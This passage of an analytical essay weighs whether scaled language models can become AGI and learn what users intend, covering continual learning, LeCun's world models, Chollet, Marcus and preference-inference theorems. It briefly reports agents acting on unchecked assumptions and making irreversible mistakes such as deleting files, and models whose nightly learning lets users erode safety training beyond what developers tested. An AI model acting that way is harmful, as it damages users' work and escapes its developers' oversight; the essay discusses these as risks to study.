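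Karpathy soon changed his mind about how useful agents are. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still complained that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them, and that they don't ask for clarification or push back when they should. In February 2026 he called agents reliable but said they needed human judgement and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He now has a stake in the success of scaling, because he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May (Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*).

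His change of mind counts against the view that agents can't do serious work without continual learning. They became far more useful to him within weeks, even though their parameters stayed fixed during use. But several of the faults he still found are failures to track the user's intentions, particularly failures to ask questions.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less certain that anything is missing. In December 2025 he said that developers should push scaling as far as possible, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed, though, that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs. The gaps he has mentioned include continual learning and long-term planning.

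### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed a larger change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models have used up most of the good human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They want agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Today, a human rater often judges an answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. Under their proposal, rewards would come from measured results in the world.

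One of their examples describes an agent that is close to an autonomous partner. A user asks for help getting fitter, and the agent tries to improve some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user is unhappy with the results, the agent changes the combination. This gives the agent a reason to learn what the user meant by "fitter". But the method depends on the user noticing when the numbers improve and her health doesn't.

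In an interview that September, Sutton went further than Sutskever and Hassabis, who expect to build on much of what exists. As Patel summarizes Sutton's position in *Richard Sutton*, language models can't learn on the job, so more scaling won't remove the need for a new architecture. He expects that architecture to eliminate the special training phase and make the current approach obsolete. Patel replied that learning by imitation and learning from experience complement each other. The history of Go supports Patel. AlphaGo began by imitating human games and still beat the best players in the world, although a successor that learned without them became stronger.

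Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant updating, because the world is so much more complex than any agent. Sutton credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence, a more favorable view than the "dead end" in the title of Patel's interview. He also says catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. But that method mainly addresses a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn anything new, so the claim about forgetting still needs a demonstration at scale.

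Sutton's own design, the OaK architecture, also depends on continual learning, the ability he says language models lack. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), which announces a talk he gave in August of that year, says that every component of the design learns continually. According to galtay's notes on the talk, Sutton thought part of the design had to wait until continual deep learning works, so replacing language models would not by itself supply the missing ability.

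### How a partner could learn one person's habits

Suppose the owner of the accounts folder hires a human assistant. After six months he knows that in March "tidy" means "ready to show the bank", that she hates phone calls before ten, and that she keeps everything from one supplier. He learned most of this from her corrections, her tone and what she did with his work, rather than from stated rules.

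Pretraining can't supply this knowledge, because nobody has published it. The essay that discusses AlphaStar similarly argues that a system that needs huge amounts of data has little to learn from in psychotherapy, because privacy keeps almost all sessions unrecorded. Patel expects a fleet of AI consultants to pool what they learn, with diminishing returns as the fleet grows. A comment quotes his guess that the returns would follow a power law in the number of copies deployed. But this owner's assistant would learn nothing about her from copies that work for other people, so it has to learn from her. It could keep what it learns in three ways.

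**Long context.** The developer can put the whole history of their work into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about two million tokens, or 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. If the owner's emails, files and conversations come to 20,000 tokens a day, a window of one million tokens lasts 50 working days. A longer window is more expensive, and a model may overlook much of what it contains, though models are quickly getting better at this. One test hides eight similar passages in a million tokens of conversation and asks for a particular one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on it, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. This is good evidence for broad scaling, but finding a passage that the question describes is easier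 than noticing a habit that shows up only across fifty days.

**External memory.** Software can save notes and old conversations in a database and feed the relevant ones back to the model. Current assistants appear to remember their users this way. Transformer compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The database can grow without limit, and its owner can read it and delete what is wrong. But the model has to choose what to save before it is clear what will matter. It may note that the owner likes short emails but leave out that she writes long ones to the bank. The search may also miss a useful note because a new request uses different words.

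**Weight updates.** The third way is to change the model's parameters, also called weights, so that the model itself gains the habit. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which developers can reduce by mixing old training material with the new, or by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. The most popular version of the second method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It replaces a matrix of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, and trains only *B* and *A*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. That is small enough to store a separate addition for each customer, but Transformer expresses doubt that an addition of this size can hold large new skills.

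Other designs let part of the network learn during use. In Google's Titans, a small memory module updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning has different parts of a network learn at different speeds. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, tries to store what a model picks up from its context in its weights. A model that can see a worked example acts as the teacher, and the same model without the example learns to match it. This caused much less forgetting than ordinary training on examples. One model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones, though an assistant learns far more skills than that in a year.

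Weight updates also raise a safety problem that the other two methods mostly avoid. Malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, as Transformer notes, and well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. A developer's safety tests cover only the model as it was when tested, and a model that learns every night soon differs from that version.

### The reply that this is only engineering

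Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it satisfactorily in 2026, which has less than three months left. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei suggested that AGI might not need continual learning at all. A million tokens is as much as a person reads in days or weeks, and he regards longer context as an engineering problem. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

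In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people can manage without continual learning in practice, because once he has worked out how to get a model to do a task, the task stays solved. This works for tasks he can describe, such as formatting a transcript, but less well for habits that the owner of the accounts folder has never put into words.

These replies are plausible for many jobs, and the jump in long-context scores shows that at least one of the gaps was partly an engineering problem. Researchers could settle whether the others are too by following an assistant with fixed weights as it works for one person over six months, and counting how often she has to correct it. They would compare the result with a human assistant's in the same job. They would count mistakes about unstated habits separately, because explicit instructions are easy to handle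 with a notes file, and repeat the trial with a larger model from the same family.

The broad scaling claim would pass if the model's need for corrections fell about as fast as the human's, or if the larger model closed most of the remaining gap. If both models stopped improving after the first few weeks while a system that updates its weights kept getting better, Patel would be right that something is missing. People could still disagree about whether the fix was incremental. Nightly LoRA training can fairly be called incremental because it uses methods developers already have. But if passing the trial required a new learning rule of the kind Sutskever and Sutton are looking for, the fix would not be incremental and the broad claim would have failed.

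## The case that a different kind of system is needed

Yann LeCun is the best-known critic who thinks language models won't reach AGI, however much developers scale them or add to them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent years leading AI research at Meta. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told the Google executive James Manyika that he has no doubt machines will eventually match people in every domain. He considers human intelligence too specialised to call general, since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, so he prefers the term "human-level AI" for a system with all the capabilities of people.

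### World models and planning

LeCun's main complaint is that language models learn to predict text rather than the results of actions. He wants a world model, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state (quoted in Brown University, 2026). A system with such a model can plan. For example, before deleting a bank statement from the accounts folder, an agent could predict what the folder would look like afterwards, find that one payment would no longer have a document, and choose another action.

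LeCun says a pure language model does no such search. It writes one token after another and does the same amount of calculation for each, whether the question is easy or hard. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things these models are not good at. His claims about mathematics and tools hold up poorly now, given the MATH results and today's agents.

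The best reply is that developers have already added search by using more inference compute, which also lets a model do more calculation on harder questions. LeCun accepts in the conversation with Manyika that some systems now search among candidate answers, but he says they are no longer pure language models. He is right, but this is a problem only for defenders of strict scaling. Sutskever's claim that predicting text well requires an understanding of reality also has some support, since researchers have found traces of the game board inside networks trained only on lists of moves.

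LeCun also objects to the cost of patching models. Developers pay experts to write good answers and retrain the model on them, but people can ask an unlimited number of questions. A model that seemed brilliant may fail at something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question. Sutskever makes a similar complaint about generalisation, but LeCun draws a more radical conclusion.

### LeCun's alternative

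LeCun's alternative starts from a difficulty with video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view, so a network that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average, as he explains in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, which is grey, even though the pixel will be either black or white.

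LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a simplified representation of a future scene. An encoder turns the present scene *x* into a list of numbers, *s*ₓ, and the future scene *y* into another list, *s*ᵧ. A predictor takes *s*ₓ, an action *a* and a variable *z*, which represents information about the future that the present scene doesn't provide, and estimates *s*ᵧ. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and *s*ᵧ. Because the encoder and the predictor learn together, the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf, and keep the position of an approaching car. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and ignores the individual molecules.

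This kind of training fails if the encoder gives every scene the same numbers, because the prediction error is then zero even though the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. One remedy, VICReg, penalises the encoder when any of its numbers stops varying from scene to scene or when two of them carry the same information. Training also has to limit how much information *z* can hold, since otherwise *z* could contain the answer.

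To plan, the system proposes a sequence of actions, runs the predictor once for each action and adds up the costs of the predicted states. One cost measures the distance from the goal, and others, which LeCun calls guardrails, penalise unsafe states. The system then searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. It can plan at several levels. In LeCun's example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris, the upper level sets the goal of reaching the airport, and a lower level plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

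Fixed guardrails would be attractive in an autonomous partner, but somebody still has to supply an objective that represents what the owner wants. The system can't determine which results the owner would like just by predicting the results of actions.

LeCun is developing the idea at AMI Labs, a Paris company that launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. In March it announced $1.03 billion in funding at a valuation of about $4.5 billion (Sacra's *AMI Labs* lists the investors). At that point it was still training models and had nothing in production, according to Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data*.

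The clearest result so far comes from LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns directly from pixels. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* reports that it matched or beat systems with large pretrained encoders on some simple control tasks but did worse in visually complex 3D environments. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, which suggests that it had learned some basic physics. It has only about 15 million parameters and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models, according to French Tech Journal. LeCun's co-authors work at the Montreal institute Mila and at Meta, so AMI Labs shares the credit. These results are promising for robotics, but they are weak evidence about whether a JEPA could do an accountant's job. Even if LeCun is right about language models, he could be wrong about what should replace them.

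### Does a child see more data than a language model reads?

LeCun also argues that text carries too little information about the world. In his current comparison, a large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.

Model: 20 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or 60 terabytes

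Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 115 terabytes

The child has therefore received almost twice as much data as the model, through the eyes alone. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 340,000 years to read the model's data.

The child's data advantage over the model used to look much bigger. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second and that the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, which gave the child more than 50 times as much data. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second for the nerves, which reduces the ratio by a factor of ten. Larger training sets and a higher figure for bytes per token reduce it by another factor of three. If developers doubled their data again, the model would have more data than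 the child, but presumably nobody would conclude from this that it understood the world.

Counting bytes also ignores how repetitive vision is. By LeCun's arithmetic, a child who spends an hour looking at the bedroom ceiling takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens or 30,000 novels. That total doesn't show how much the child learned in the hour. A defender could answer that some repetition is useful, because a network can only learn to predict scenes whose parts depend on one another, but that explains only how a system can learn from video.

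Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument, because they receive no images yet learn to talk, reason and find their way around. Like sighted children, they touch and move things and notice what happens. LeCun's case therefore looks stronger as an argument for learning from action than as one about the volume of visual data.

### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, or how much skill a learner gets out of its data (quoted in Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*). Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it can handle tasks that differ more from its experience, with less prior knowledge and less practice.

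Suppose two assistants sort the owner's accounts equally well, but one has practised on 100,000 folders from similar firms and the other on only three. The second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, though the difference might show only when the owner invents a new filing system. A high score on a professional exam is likewise weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise the score by training the system on enough practice questions.

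Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make it difficult for a system to do well just by training on more data. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. Even so, the best systems now score far higher on them than early language models did. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints an undated remark in which Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years.

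One reply is Amodei's guess that wasteful training doesn't matter. A company can pay for the training once and then run millions of copies of the result. If those copies matched people at most cognitive work, they would be AGI, even if Chollet disagreed. But training in advance works only for tasks that a developer can foresee, or similar ones, and it may not cover one owner's habits.

Another difficulty is deciding whether to count pretraining when measuring how efficiently a system learns. GPT-3 looks very efficient at picking up a task from its prompt if pretraining is left out, and very inefficient if it is included. Chollet's measure counts both priors and experience against a system, so pretraining counts even if it is classed as a prior. A fair comparison would then also have to count what evolution gave people, and nobody knows how to do that. His definition is more useful for showing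 what a good test looks like than for proving that language models will fail it.

Liao and colleagues go further and argue that teams of specialised agents will generalise exponentially better than one large model. In their calculation, halving the error takes the single model 2ᴰ times as much data, where *D* is the number of dimensions in the whole input. The team needs only 2ᵈ times as much, where *d* is the much smaller number of dimensions in the hardest sub-task. They assume that the single model finds none of the structure in its data and that the team always sends a task to the right specialist. Large models clearly find structure, or no realistic amount of text would be enough to train them. A team of agents built from today's models would also count as broad scaling.

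### Small errors over long answers

LeCun's most quoted argument is against autoregressive models, which write answers by basing each token on those before it. He calls them "doomed" in his slides. He used the same word at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the model can never return to that set, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, this is about 37%. When *n* is 10,000, it is less than one in 20,000. LeCun wrote in 2024 that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

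Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he discussed the argument with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The assumption about recovery is weaker still. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and correct it. Its chance of being wrong then rises and falls again, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow.

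The result is very different if a model that has gone wrong can recover, with probability *r* at each token. Over a long answer, the model leaves the correct path as often as it returns, so *P* × *e* = (1 − *P*) × *r*, where *P* is the probability of being on track. This gives *P* = *r*/(*e* + *r*), which doesn't depend on length. The table uses an invented value of 2% for *r*, so the model takes 50 tokens on average to correct itself.

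| Tokens in the answer | On track, no recovery | On track, 2% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 95.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 95.2% |

Miranda treats the choice between the two models as an empirical question. Agents now write programs of many thousands of tokens that pass their tests, so either they recover from mistakes or they make very few. Without recovery, *e* would have to be below 0.00007 for half of all 10,000-token answers to be correct.

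LeCun's formula still applies to mistakes that nobody can undo. An agent can correct an error in a long proof or program, but it can't restore a deleted file that has no backup or take back an email it has sent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one token in a thousand and can correct 99% of its mistakes. Its rate of irreversible mistakes is 0.00001 per token, which gives it a 99% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 tokens but only a 37% chance over 100,000. An agent that works alone for days may write far more than that.

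### Neural networks and symbols

An agent recovers from mistakes more easily when something outside the model, such as a test suite, can detect them. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks also need help from symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it failed to copy the final 1. The explicit rule "output *x*" works for every value of *x*, including those nobody has tried. Marcus wants hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems that combine the flexibility of networks with the reliability of such rules.

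Leading systems already combine neural networks with symbolic tools to some extent. A model can write a program for an interpreter to run, and the interpreter follows explicit rules exactly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules. In 2025 Marcus claimed that reasoning models with code interpreters had vindicated neurosymbolic AI.

He has a point, but this kind of system falls short of what he has asked for. If the owner of the accounts folder asks for the year's total spending, a model can write a program that adds up 3,000 payments without an arithmetic error. But the model has to decide whether a refund should reduce the total, and if it decides wrongly, the interpreter will still add up the wrong numbers. In these systems the symbols check or carry out what the network proposes. Marcus has also asked for a more ambitious system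 that keeps explicit knowledge about people, objects and events and reasons with it, which an interpreter doesn't provide.

Supporters of broad scaling can accept interpreters and proof checkers without conceding much. Sutton's Bitter Lesson doesn't count against these tools, since a general-purpose interpreter contains no knowledge of specific fields such as accounting. More computing power also lets a model write and test more programs. If Marcus counts every model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, most of the industry already agrees with him, and the remaining disagreement is about explicit knowledge. For an autonomous partner, the bigger limitation is that no existing proof checker can verify that its work matches what the owner meant.

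### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

LeCun, Chollet and Marcus all think some other design could succeed. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no method of learning from data can produce human-like cognition in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The only limit on the program is a maximum size, *K*, which represents the available memory.

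Ingenia's target is also very low. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ the human-like ones in situation *s*, and *A*(*s*) the behaviour that the learned program chooses. The program has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method doesn't even have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible in the same sense.

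The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and is promised that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, the solver could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new ones. If any program clearly beat a coin toss, that would reveal the first case. If none did, that would suggest the second. Ingenia's method would then solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

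"Intractable" here means that the work grows too fast for any computer to keep up. If the work doubled with each added bit, for example, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 37 years for a 60-bit situation and 40 trillion years for a 100-bit one (about a dozen letters of text). Van Rooij and colleagues infer that today's systems are at best "decoys" whose resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing.

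Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a serious gap in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. Their informal argument is about data on human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random. A method could learn very well from human behaviour but fail on the cryptographic data, and then it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can learn everything, but van Rooij and colleagues didn't show that human behaviour is among the things no such method can learn, as their argument requires.

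Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the proof to image recognition instead of human-like cognition. The same mathematics would then imply that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Repairing the proof would be difficult, because it would require a definition of human-like behaviour precise enough to prove theorems about. The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn easily from photographs because their bias suits photographs, and a suitable bias for human behaviour may exist too. Arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that are impossible to learn from examples, might not save the proof.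 People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a system that could see the paper might learn those calculations much more easily.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. He doesn't claim that learning human-like cognition is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Even a sound version of the proof would do little to support LeCun, because Ingenia could use his method too.

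In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a separate claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and the processes that exhibit intelligence are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. Open-ended environments also keep changing, so even a long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future.

Landgrebe and Smith's opponents sometimes cite theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function. This is a weak reply because the theorems don't provide a way to find the right network from limited data. Landgrebe and Smith also discount rising benchmark scores, which they attribute partly to flawed tests and to test questions leaking into the training data. But they require too much of a machine. AGI would only have to do as well as people, who deal with open-ended environments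 every day without an accurate mathematical model of them.

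## Why more data might not reveal what people intend

The critics in the last section doubt that larger language models will become capable enough. A separate argument is that even a capable enough model, trained on more of the same data, can't learn what people want if the data doesn't contain the answer. Researchers have made this argument about text, observed behaviour and the ratings developers use in training. There are also some wishes that nobody can know without asking.

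### The octopus on the cable

The best-known version of this argument about text is *Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the intent a speaker uses it to convey, so understanding a sentence means recovering that intent. The conventional meaning of the words is only a start. "Clean up this folder before the audit" has the same conventional meaning in every office, even when the speakers want different things done. The listener also has to use what she knows about the situation and guess what the speaker has in mind.

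"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

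Bender and Koller argue that listening for longer would not help the octopus in their thought experiment, which learns language only by intercepting people's messages. People keep forming new intents, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They similarly argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub can't learn to work out a program's output if it has never seen what any program does when it runs.

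The part about memorising is weak because a learner can also find a general rule, as Gwern argued about addition, and people's writing depends on the world they write about. An octopus that had read thousands of accounts of bear attacks could repeat and adapt the advice in them without ever having seen a bear. As a small example, the networks that learned only from lists of moves contained traces of the game board, which they had never observed. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning from text, but they deny that this connects the words to things.

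When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but this doesn't refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. Current chatbots have learned from more than text. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from richer data, "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". Their examples include text with photographs, conversations labelled by whether they succeeded, and the tests that programmers store alongside their code, if a developer has equipped the model to interpret them. Developers now train models on images, on the results of the models' own commands and on people's feedback, so the octopus argument applies to few leading systems. The condition that the data must represent intent still matters, because a photograph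 of a folder doesn't show what its owner wants done with it.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

Actions are better evidence of what people want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go. She may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, or she may simply be erratic. They propose that observers choose among such explanations by running a model of planning in reverse. For each possible goal, the observer works out what a fairly sensible person would do, and then compares that with what the woman did:

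P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The term before it comes from assuming that people are rational, in the sense that they tend to take efficient routes to their goals. Specifically, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option.

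Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. In some mazes the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it. Participants then thought goal B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B start out equally likely and the third goal is ruled out. If the wall is solid, the detour has a probability of 0.8 under either goal, so seeing it doesn't change the chance of either. If the wall has a gap, the detour's probability is still 0.8 for A but only 0.1 for B, so the chance that the goal is B falls from 50% to 11%. The best version of the model predicted the participants' judgements closely. The task was easy in one respect, because every possible goal was marked on the screen.

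Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to a whole reward function, which scores every action in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, whereas the inverse method starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. An assistant that had learned the owner's reward function could do more than copy her, such as finding a faster way to prepare for the audit or dealing with a kind of document she had never handled.

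Several reward functions always fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change any choices, and watching the person in more situations can remove much of the rest. Assuming that people act rationally causes more trouble. People make systematic mistakes, and a learner that treats mistakes as choices will draw the wrong conclusion from them. If the owner forgets every March to file her receipts, the learner may conclude that she doesn't want them filed.

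### Maria and the cake

A learner could try to drop that assumption and infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner includes all her biases. The learner sees only the policy, π = *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

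Suppose Maria chooses cake over fruit at lunch every day. The table gives four explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and prefers cake | +1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| She is anti-rational and prefers fruit | −1 | +1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Fruit |
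| Her policy ignores reward | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever it is worth to her | Either |
| She wants to eat healthily but gives in | −1 | +1 | Follows her plans, except when she sees sugar | Fruit |

All four explanations predict cake with certainty. A hundred more lunches would therefore leave their relative probabilities exactly where they started.

Watching Maria in other situations doesn't solve the problem either. If the price of cake triples and she switches to fruit, the first explanation needs a new reward function that takes money into account. The second can use the same function with every sign reversed, and a planner that seeks the lowest score will still match her behaviour. This works for any policy, because the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has nothing left to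 observe. That knowledge would presumably include what she says. Saying she loves cake is one more action, and an anti-rational Maria would say it too.

The mistake could cause a large loss. Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function is possible. Whatever a helper does, its loss under at least one of these functions is half the worst loss any helper could cause.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They find that this doesn't help, for the following reasons:

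1. Turning the first explanation into the second takes two minus signs, which add only a few characters to the program. Simplicity therefore can't tell a reward function from its opposite.
2. Every explanation has to reproduce Maria's policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. "Do this and ignore the reward" is hardly any longer. The third explanation is therefore among the simplest, though it says nothing about what she wants.
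3. The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer. It has to specify how strong Maria's weakness for sugar is, when it takes over, and which of her choices count as lapses. Much of this goes beyond what she does.

The last point is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both within and between cultures, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. The main result holds without it, because the first point alone means that choosing the simplest explanation won't identify the right one. The proof does assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single character long.

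People can nevertheless infer what others want from what they do. Maria's colleagues see the same lunches, and most of them would agree that she likes cake, or that she is struggling with a diet. None would suggest that she hates cake and always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include views about what counts as acting reasonably. The theorem therefore applies to learners, human or machine, that start without such assumptions.

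Language models may pick up these assumptions from text. Novels, advice columns and court judgments are full of remarks about people who wanted to stop but couldn't, or who said yes out of politeness. A model that predicts such passages well has to learn how people usually explain behaviour. The theorem still applies, because somebody has to decide that what people write about each other's wishes is evidence of those wishes, and that decision is itself a normative assumption. But it is an easy assumption to accept, and a developer who relies on a model's account of what a user wants has already made it. Given that assumption, more text could well help, because it covers more cases in which people distinguish a wish from a lapse.

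A model that learns people's assumptions will also learn the mistaken ones. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested several models, including GPT-4o, against a large collection of human decisions. The models treated people as more rational than they are, both when predicting their choices and when imitating them. People make the same mistake about each other, which suggests that the models absorbed it from them. A partner that relied on this assumption might well treat an owner's forgotten receipts as a deliberate omission.

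Those models are now old, and larger ones may do better. The closest evidence here on size comes from Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), who gave models experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions of preference more like people, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. The experiments measured the models' own choices, so they don't show how well models predict other people's. But the results are a reason to doubt that scale makes every part of a model's behaviour more human.

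### Wishes that nobody has expressed

Good assumptions help a partner interpret evidence of what someone intends, but sometimes there is no evidence. The owner of the accounts folder may be planning to sell the firm and have told nobody. She may not know whether she wants the invoices sorted by date or by supplier until she has seen both, or she may change her mind later. A model can't learn these things in pretraining, because they are private or don't exist yet.

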